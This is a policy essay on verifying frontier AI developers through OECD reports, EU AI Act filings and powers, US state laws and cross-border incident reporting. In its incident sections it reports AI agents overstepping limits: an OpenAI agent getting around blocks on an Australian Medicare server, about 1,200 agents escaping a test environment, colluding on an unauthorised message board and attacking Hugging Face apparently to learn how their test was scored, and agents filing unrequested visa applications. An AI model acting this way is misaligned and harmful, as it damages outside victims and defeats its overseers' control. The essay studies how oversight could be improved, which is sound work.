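Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. A collector could also require a document to support each important answer. It should keep a dated copy of each document, because the content at a link may change.

Some evidence can't be public, and the OECD tells companies to leave confidential material out of their reports, but it reserves the right to request additional non-public information. A body with secure storage and a few technical staff could use a similar right for spot checks, choosing one answer from each report and asking for the records behind it. Developers wouldn't know in advance which answer the body would choose, so they would have a reason to keep evidence for all of them.

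### Naming companies that don't reply

The OECD's list shows only who reported, so a reader has to know the industry to notice that Meta is missing. A body collecting reports could instead list every developer it asked and mark those that didn't reply. Even if this changed no company's behaviour, governments would know which developers they had the least information about.

The collector would need a neutral rule for deciding which companies to ask, perhaps based on the computing power used to train a company's largest model. Otherwise, companies could reasonably complain that they had been singled out. The collector would also have to distinguish companies that refuse to report from those that are ineligible. DeepSeek, for example, is ineligible under the OECD's current rules, so it would be unfair to list it as "no reply".

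### Annual reports or a report for each release

The OECD asks organisations to report at least every 12 months. Anthropic's latest report is labelled as covering the second quarter of 2026, but the OECD published it on 2 October, three months after that quarter ended. If a developer released a new model during such a gap, its latest published report would not cover that model.

An annual report works well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Test results apply to a particular model, so a developer should report them at each release and when it starts using a new model internally. Reporting this often would take more work, but a careful developer could mostly copy the dates, versions and scores onto a one-page form from records it would keep anyway.

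### Breadth and depth

With its second version, the OECD is trying to reach more organisations, especially small and medium-sized businesses. Reports from smaller firms can help customers choose between them, and having participants in many countries may make it easier to maintain political support for the scheme. Bogen and colleagues note that small firms often lack the staff to work out what a vague question requires, so a simpler form should help them.

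For severe risks, though, how much the few frontier developers disclose matters most. Only about five of the 35 reports from 2026 came from major developers of general-purpose models. An international body would learn more about hacking risks from detailed answers by ten major developers than from short answers by 500 organisations that mostly use other companies' models.

The body could give everyone a short form and frontier developers an additional long one. The OECD's distinction between roles would help identify frontier developers, but a small start-up and OpenAI can both be model developers, so the body would also need a threshold based on capability or computing power.

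Participation might fall if the long form asked for too much. Bogen and colleagues warn that demands for detail could discourage companies, especially smaller ones. The workload is a weak excuse for a frontier developer, which has plenty of staff and already has much of the material. They also suggest that companies may resist easier comparison because it could show where their practices fall short of their peers'. This seems a more serious obstacle. The body could reduce this worry a little by publishing all the long forms on the same day, so that no company has to reveal its weaknesses before its competitors do.

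## Using information that the law compels

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the OECD's questionnaire. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that sell a general-purpose AI model in the EU if they withhold information or give false answers. No other body above the level of a state has this power over frontier developers. The EU has it because its laws, unlike an ordinary treaty, bind companies directly.

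### What developers file in Brussels

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning a potential for large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these harms include cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, and must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

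A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes two main documents that a company must give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models.

One document the company must provide is its safety framework, which must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the framework. Each update lists the changes and the reasons for them, so Developer A couldn't quietly raise its hacking threshold just before a launch.

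The other document, the Model Report, is closer to what a checker needs. It contains all test results relevant to systemic risks and describes how the company ran and scored each test. If Developer A ran its hacking test five times, it would have to report all five results. The Model Report also covers the model's safeguards and their limitations. Developer A would have to attach any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why no outsider took part.

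For each relevant test, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose Developer A's model succeeded in 92 of 400 attempts, as in the earlier example. Five random attempts would include no successes about 27% of the time. Five samples would therefore help a reader understand the test but couldn't confirm the score. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should choose the attempts itself rather than leave the choice to the developer.

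The AI Office doesn't approve models before they go on sale. A developer can file the Model Report on launch day, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. Customers may therefore be using Developer A's model before any official has read about the hacking test. The developer may also redact whatever its home state's national security laws require, which gives that state a way to keep some results from the AI Office.

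The gap is bigger for models in internal use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code asks for lighter tests throughout development, and the Model Report must describe in general terms how the company's next models may differ. But a company files that report only when it puts a model on the market, so the AI Office could learn very little about a model that Developer A never sells.

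### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

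Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it would hold back innovation, and objected to Europe's whole approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Outlook Business reported that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

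A company that refuses the Code must still obey the Act, and Article 55 (text on activeMind.legal) requires it to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. This may take just as much work, but it makes companies' evidence harder to compare. Meta could organise its evidence differently from OpenAI, and officials would have to decide whether the two were equivalent. An international body that wants comparable reports should probably insist on a common format even if it lets companies choose their own safety methods.

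### The Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must explain the request's purpose and set a deadline. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

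For these evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It could therefore rerun the hacking test on Developer A's model without Developer A learning the tasks and training its next model on them.

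When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence, but it might count against many of the people best able to do the work, since developers are the main customers for such tests.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

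The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's substantive rules, and also for giving misleading answers, denying access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested.

The fines for false information and denied access are especially useful for verification. Without them, a developer that expected a bad result could refuse to cooperate and face a penalty only if the Commission proved the underlying breach by other means.

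### The first requests

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where they are not enough. A dialogue can be quicker than a formal procedure, but outsiders learn little about what developers promised to do or whether they did it.

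Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned training data and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology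 commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers but didn't name the companies.

By mid-October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq's account suggests that many were about copyright. A request for information doesn't establish that a company has broken the law. The Commission has published too little to show how useful the answers were.

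The Commission doesn't want to rely only on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. An engineer who saw Developer A discard four of its five test runs could therefore tell the AI Office, which could request the missing logs.

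### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

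They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. California may learn more than the EU about this risk, because the duty applies whether or not the model is sold. But a summary is much less informative than a Model Report, and the state can't use it to rescore a test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles SB 53 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Singer and colleagues noted that Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach. All three state laws, like the EU's, require developers to report certain incidents.

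China's rules have a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, they were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable.

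This guidance is mostly about the content of a model's answers. Developer A could file a complete set of acceptable answers without revealing whether its model can attack a network. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Chinese officials may well ask for more in private, but an international body couldn't assume that a filing in Beijing contains the same kind of evidence as one in Brussels.

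### Passing information to an international body

An international body can read the published frameworks and summaries without anyone's permission. The most useful evidence is in the confidential filings, and the authorities that hold those filings have only limited rights to share them.

EU officials have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The European Commission's *Recital 167* presents confidentiality as a condition of trustful cooperation. This seems right, because developers would be less open in the compliance dialogues if they expected a leak.

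Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Giving sensitive details to a few officials with strict duties of secrecy is much less risky than publishing them. Sharing them with an international body that had secure storage and similar duties would be closer in risk to sharing them with a regulator, but the body would still need a legal right to receive them.

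Article 78 offers one possible route, since it lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with the regulatory authorities of non-EU countries, where necessary, under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. A UN agency isn't any country's regulator, so the provision doesn't clearly cover it. Even the International Network might have trouble qualifying, because some national AI institutes test models without regulating anyone. The safest solution would be to amend the Act to name the receiving body, but this could take years.

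American law is no easier for an international body to use. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list foreign authorities. It also exempts confidential reports from the state's public records law, so an international body couldn't get them through a records request.

The developer's consent would avoid most of these problems. Developer A can send its own Model Report to anyone, unless a contract or its home state's law forbids it. It could also sign a waiver allowing the AI Office to discuss the report with the international body. Companies often sign such waivers when several competition authorities review the same merger, because they want the authorities to reach consistent decisions quickly.

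A developer with something to hide can refuse consent. To make this less likely, developers could consent in advance by signing a standard waiver when they join a shared standard, before they know whether their next test result will be embarrassing. A developer could also send the international body a milder version of its report than the one it gave the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore give the body a digital fingerprint of its own copy. If the fingerprint didn't match the body's copy, the body would know that the files differed, but it would have to ask the developer what had changed.

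### How securities regulators share evidence

Financial regulators already exchange confidential evidence about companies across borders. More than 120 authorities have signed their main arrangement, a 2002 memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO).

Suppose someone uses a broker in Singapore to buy shares in an American company the day before a takeover. The American regulator suspects insider trading but has no power over the broker. It sends Singapore's regulator a written request, explaining what it suspects, what information it needs and why. Singapore's regulator can obtain records showing who controlled the account, what they bought, when and at what price, and where the money came from. It can also take a statement from the broker.

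The American regulator must keep the material confidential and use it for the purposes it stated, which can include enforcement. Singapore can refuse to help if doing so would require it to break domestic law or would harm its public or national interest, or if it is already prosecuting the same people over the same facts. It can't refuse merely because the conduct would have been legal under its own law.

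The memorandum isn't legally binding. It works because IOSCO checks applicants' laws before admitting them. An authority must show that domestic law, including secrecy law, allows it to obtain the listed information and share it with foreign counterparts. Several countries changed their laws to qualify. Members made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by 2015, so the arrangement took more than a decade to become routine.

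An AI version could begin with a short list of what members may request, such as Model Reports, test logs and the dates when a developer changed its safeguards. If a model from Developer A attacked a hospital in Canada, a Canadian authority could ask the AI Office for the results of the hacking test. The authority would have to explain its purpose and protect the results, but it wouldn't need to persuade Developer A to cooperate.

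IOSCO's experience also suggests that American states could take part. The securities regulators of Ontario and Quebec have signed its memorandum, which they could do because it isn't a treaty. California might be able to join a similar arrangement for AI, but it would probably have to amend SB 53 first, and the federal government could object.

Securities regulators in many countries already had the power to compel evidence, whereas very few governments can demand a frontier developer's test logs. An institute that tests models only with the developer's permission couldn't offer other members much in return for their information. IOSCO's exchanges also usually begin with a suspicion about something that has already happened. Similar exchanges about AI would help members investigate an attack, but wouldn't give an international body advance warning that a developer was about to release a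 dangerous model. To provide that warning, members would need to agree to share certain filings automatically.

### National filings or one international filing

A single international filing might be simpler. Developer A would complete one form with one set of definitions, and every participating government could read it. Small states would get the same evidence as large ones without having to set up their own AI Offices.

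The present laws would give those governments quite different evidence. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations counts as having systemic risk in the EU but falls below California's threshold. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A test result on a model's hacking ability could therefore concern the EU's AI Office without appearing in the developer's assessment for California. An international body that only collected national filings could mistake these legal differences for differences between companies.

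Avoiding duplication is a weaker reason for a single filing, because running the tests is the expensive part and a developer can use the same results in several forms. Multiple filings can also help a checker. If Developer A reported 92 successes in Brussels and 70 in Sacramento for the same run, the checker would have good reason to ask for the logs.

The main problem with a single filing is that a new international body would probably be unable to punish a false answer. The Commission can fine a developer for misleading it, so a report to the Commission is likely to be more reliable. I would therefore keep national filings for now, but give them a common core that lists the models and their test dates, conditions and scores. Each government could add its own questions.

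Drug regulators offer a precedent. Since the early 2000s, drug companies have submitted applications in a largely common format to regulators in the United States, the EU and Japan, with a separate section for regional requirements. A company can reuse most of its work, and officials know where to find the results of a particular trial. Each regulator still makes its own decision and enforces its own law.

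This approach would still fail if an important home state refused to share. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration criticised the EU's Code. The administration could use national security law to limit what American developers file abroad, and China's government could forbid a developer from giving its test logs to a foreign authority. If either did so, the international body would have detailed information about some frontier developers and very little about their main competitors.

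A dispute over company audits suggests that such refusals need not be permanent. For years, China stopped American inspectors from fully examining the audit records of Chinese companies listed in the United States. A 2020 American law threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the two governments agreed on inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. American inspectors reported complete access later that year. China had promised to cooperate when it signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2007, but it gave full access only after its companies were threatened with losing a market they valued. Few states could make a similar threat to a frontier developer.

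## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Most of the filings described so far are due on a schedule or when a model goes on sale. Serious incidents need to be reported sooner, because the victim may have a security flaw that others could exploit. A serious incident here means one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) broke into computers belonging to companies and to an Australian government agency. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, developers often disclosed such cases weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

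### What a reporting rule has to settle

Suppose Developer A's model escapes onto the internet during a test of its hacking ability and copies a staff list from a hospital in another country. A reporting rule must specify whether this counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins, whom Developer A must tell first, what becomes public, and who may question the company.

During tests between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The agents didn't break into anything, but no applicant had asked for the visas. A definition of "serious incident" based on harm would probably exclude this case because nobody was hurt, while one based on unauthorised actions would include it along with many trivial events.

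Near misses are also worth reporting, because an attack that fails against one organisation might harm another with weaker defences. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* describes an AI agent's failed attempt to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. A monitoring lab in San Francisco made the attempt public.

The reporting deadline could run from when the incident happens, when the developer first suspects it, or when the developer has confirmed the facts. The last option suits developers best, because they can delay the report for as long as they keep investigating.

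### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California).

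The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks meant to stop it.

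OpenAI's security team searched billions of past agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

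OpenAI sent that email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese announced it on 24 September.

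The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, so either the news hadn't reached Altman or he didn't formally pass it on.

### What a deadline would have changed

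Three existing sets of rules each give developers a deadline for reporting incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns threats to national security, suggests a stricter deadline. The dates below assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, though it may have known a little earlier.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Days before the actual email | Who receives it |
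|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 | The state's emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | The state's new AI office |
| 2025 proposal | 24 hours | 13 August | 28 | A national government agency |

Probably none of the three existing rules covered this breach. Under the EU's Code, OpenAI could have argued that reading general statistics wasn't a serious breach, or that the AI Act didn't apply to an unreleased model. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but nothing known about the Medicare agent fits that description. The RAISE Act largely follows SB 53's definition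 and wasn't yet in force.

Even if the rules had applied, the reports would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or New York, and none of the three sets of rules requires a developer to tell the victim. An official in one of those places might have warned Australia by late August, but only if confidentiality rules allowed it and the official knew whom to call.

The bigger limitation is that a reporting deadline counted from discovery can't shorten the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that delay, a rule would have to make developers check their agents' activity within a set time. If OpenAI had had to review each run within a week and report any breach within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 28 June.

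OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such a review, using around 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of old data for similar incidents. Checking new runs as they finish should cost less than searching a backlog that goes back to November 2025, and a company that runs billions of agent tasks can probably afford to monitor them.

In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise frontier developers for failing to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not yet defined "rapidly". If many countries adopted similar rules, a developer whose agents had caused incidents in 30 of them might have to notify 30 regulators, unless an international body took one report and forwarded it.

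### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI responded much faster in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and tools. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day, which would have met every deadline in the table.

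By then, the victim had already made the breach public, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. Services Australia didn't know about its breach, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell it. Two cases can't prove that publicity explains the difference, and OpenAI says the Australian case was harder to understand. But the cases suggest that a deadline matters most when the victim hasn't noticed the breach. Victims may often fail to notice. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three companies, two of which learned of it from Anthropic.

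Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which gave only preliminary findings. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and said both had reduced safeguards because it was testing their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) adds that the models broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems.

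The full details emerged five weeks later, on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published their own accounts. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. Hugging Face could hardly have established this from its own server logs, which covered the intrusion but not the agents' reasoning or most of their conversations.

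OpenAI also admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). That admission is useful to other developers, but a single report written in July could easily have omitted it. The EU's Code addresses this problem by asking for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

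OpenAI and Hugging Face ran a joint investigation, and MeriTalk describes a letter pressing the White House over an investigation of its own. A government running an inquiry could demand records that a company would rather not hand over. *A proposal for an incident regime* would give a government agency the authority to get the information it needs to find an incident's cause, including extensive access to question the model directly.

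OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier runs. If it had found the breach in June, it would have had about three weeks' warning that its agents might break into outside systems. The two attacks began differently, so the warning might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it would have been a good reason to monitor the tests more closely.

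### Channels that already exist

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, only seven of which are mandatory, for details such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. If governments used it, they could compare cases without converting reports from one format to another, but the framework doesn't require anyone to file a report.

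The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects news stories and uses AI to label them. An entry added in August 2026, OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), carries a notice that the monitor doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The monitor is useful for following press coverage, but it could not have included the Medicare breach before the press reported it in September.

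Developers have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies may well be franker with each other than in public. But outsiders can't see whether a member used the channel after a particular incident, and victims outside the group, such as Services Australia, get no warning through it. The Paris Call's signatories also promise early alerts, but without a deadline.

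The US government made a firmer demand on 9 October 2026, when President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the announcement didn't specify how anyone would monitor compliance or punish a breach. Later that month, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory rules. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

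An American reporting rule would cover more frontier developers than any other single country's. But foreign victims could still depend on the US government to tell them about an incident, and it might hesitate if the incident embarrassed an important American company.

### The scientists' registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to record AI security failures. The signatories came from 34 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Within a week, the list had grown to 499 names. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

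dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reproduces the letter's three recommendations. Organisations should initially keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet. Governments and experts should help establish a body that sets standards for safely giving such models more access and tracks containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment meant to hold it. Such incidents "must be reported to the body and eventually made public", for both learning and accountability.

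No law yet backs the letter's "must". The letter also sets no deadline, and "eventually" could mean a month or ten years. Many security researchers already give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A registry could do the same, publishing earlier if the victim has already repaired its systems.

The definition may need more work. OpenAI's agent had apparently been allowed online to do its research, and it got past Medicare's defences, not OpenAI's, so a company could argue that this wasn't a containment failure. The registry would also miss an attack on a hospital by a criminal using a commercially available model, because the model would be where its developer meant it to be. A rule based on what the model did to outsiders would cover both cases.

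The EU's AI Act may be sufficient for Europe, but it gave Australia no right to a warning. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said a few days before the letter that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A registry would be useful even if the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, because engineers learn from records of such failures. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures and didn't sign the letter. The letter partly supports his explanation, describing some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports.

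### Protecting those who report

According to Arab 48, Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compares the proposed body to the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He also says countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

The aviation industry learned the value of sharing incident reports from a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend and flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the news didn't reach TWA.

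Two years later, the United States started a confidential reporting system for near misses. The aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

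The arrangement would need changes for AI developers. A pilot's report is easy to make anonymous because it is one of many thousands. There are only a few frontier developers, so a report about 1,200 escaped agents would identify the company that filed it. The international body could instead publish the flaw quickly and withhold the company's name and the details of its unreleased model for a fixed period. It would still have to tell the victim everything needed for repairs.

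A developer also has more to lose than a pilot. Its report might reveal to competitors how capable its next model is, or alarm investors before a share sale. Protection from fines may not be enough to persuade it to report, so this protection works better alongside a penalty for failing to report. A developer that reported an honest mistake on time could be exempt from regulatory fines, while one that hid the same mistake would face a large fine. Victims should keep their right to sue, because otherwise they would bear the losses from the developer's error.

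Australia is still working out this balance. Its review of the Medicare breach recommended protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement didn't include limits on how officials may use the information in a report. The government is also considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, so without clear limits, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible.

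Aviation also has rules on who may take part in an investigation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads, and the countries that registered, designed, built and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. Under similar rules for AI, Australia would lead the investigation of the Medicare case, and an American official would take part. But a crashed aircraft is in the investigators' own territory, whereas most of the evidence about the Medicare agent was on OpenAI's computers. The rules would therefore work only if the developer's home state agreed to obtain the developer's logs for the investigators.

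### A common severity scale

In nuclear power, states have a duty to warn other countries about accidents and a common way to rate how serious they are. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others at once if an accident could send significant radiation across its borders. The notice can go through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and each state must name a contact point that is available at all times.

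The contact points would work well for AI and cost little. With a list of them and a staffed desk, an international body could have passed OpenAI's warning to the right Australian officials within minutes. The duty to notify is harder to copy because it binds states, and a home state can't warn anyone about a breach that the developer hasn't reported to it. Other countries can detect radiation even if nobody notifies them, but Australia detected nothing in this case.

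The International Nuclear Event Scale, which dates from 1990, has seven levels, each meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It rates events on harm to people and the environment, loss of control inside the plant, and failure of safety measures, even when no harm followed. The highest of the three ratings determines the level, though an event that involved only failed safety measures can't go above level three.

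That last criterion would be the most useful for AI. The direct harm from the Medicare breach was minor, as Albanese said, but the agent got around the website's blocks and neither OpenAI nor the government noticed. A scale that measured only harm would rate the breach near zero, while one that also counted failed safeguards would rate it high enough to require a quick report. The visa applications could rank at the bottom of the scale, and Anthropic could report such events in monthly batches.

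Tenfold steps between levels wouldn't work for AI incidents, because nobody has a common unit for comparing stolen files with a disabled hospital. The levels could instead depend on factual questions, such as whether the model entered an outside system and changed anything there, and whether the developer stopped it or only found out later.

Competition would make the ratings contentious. Even without a commercial rival, Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level four and did not raise it to seven until a month later. Developer A would have an even stronger reason to give a low initial rating if customers compared its incidents with those of other companies. It could propose a provisional level to avoid delaying the warning, but the international body should set the final one.

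The body should also publish how many runs each company searched, because a developer that never searched its runs would report no incidents. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, while OpenAI searched billions of runs and has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Those figures don't show which company's agents are safer.

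## Testing the models

An incident report describes what a model has already done, but a government tester can look for the same abilities before release by giving the model similar tasks in a closed environment. Suppose Developer A reports that its new model succeeded in 92 of 400 hacking attempts, or 23%. A tester with access to the model can run 400 attempts of its own. About 95% of the time, two honestly run tests of this size would produce scores within six percentage points of each other. A result of 26% would therefore fit Developer A's claim, but a result of 35% would need an explanation.

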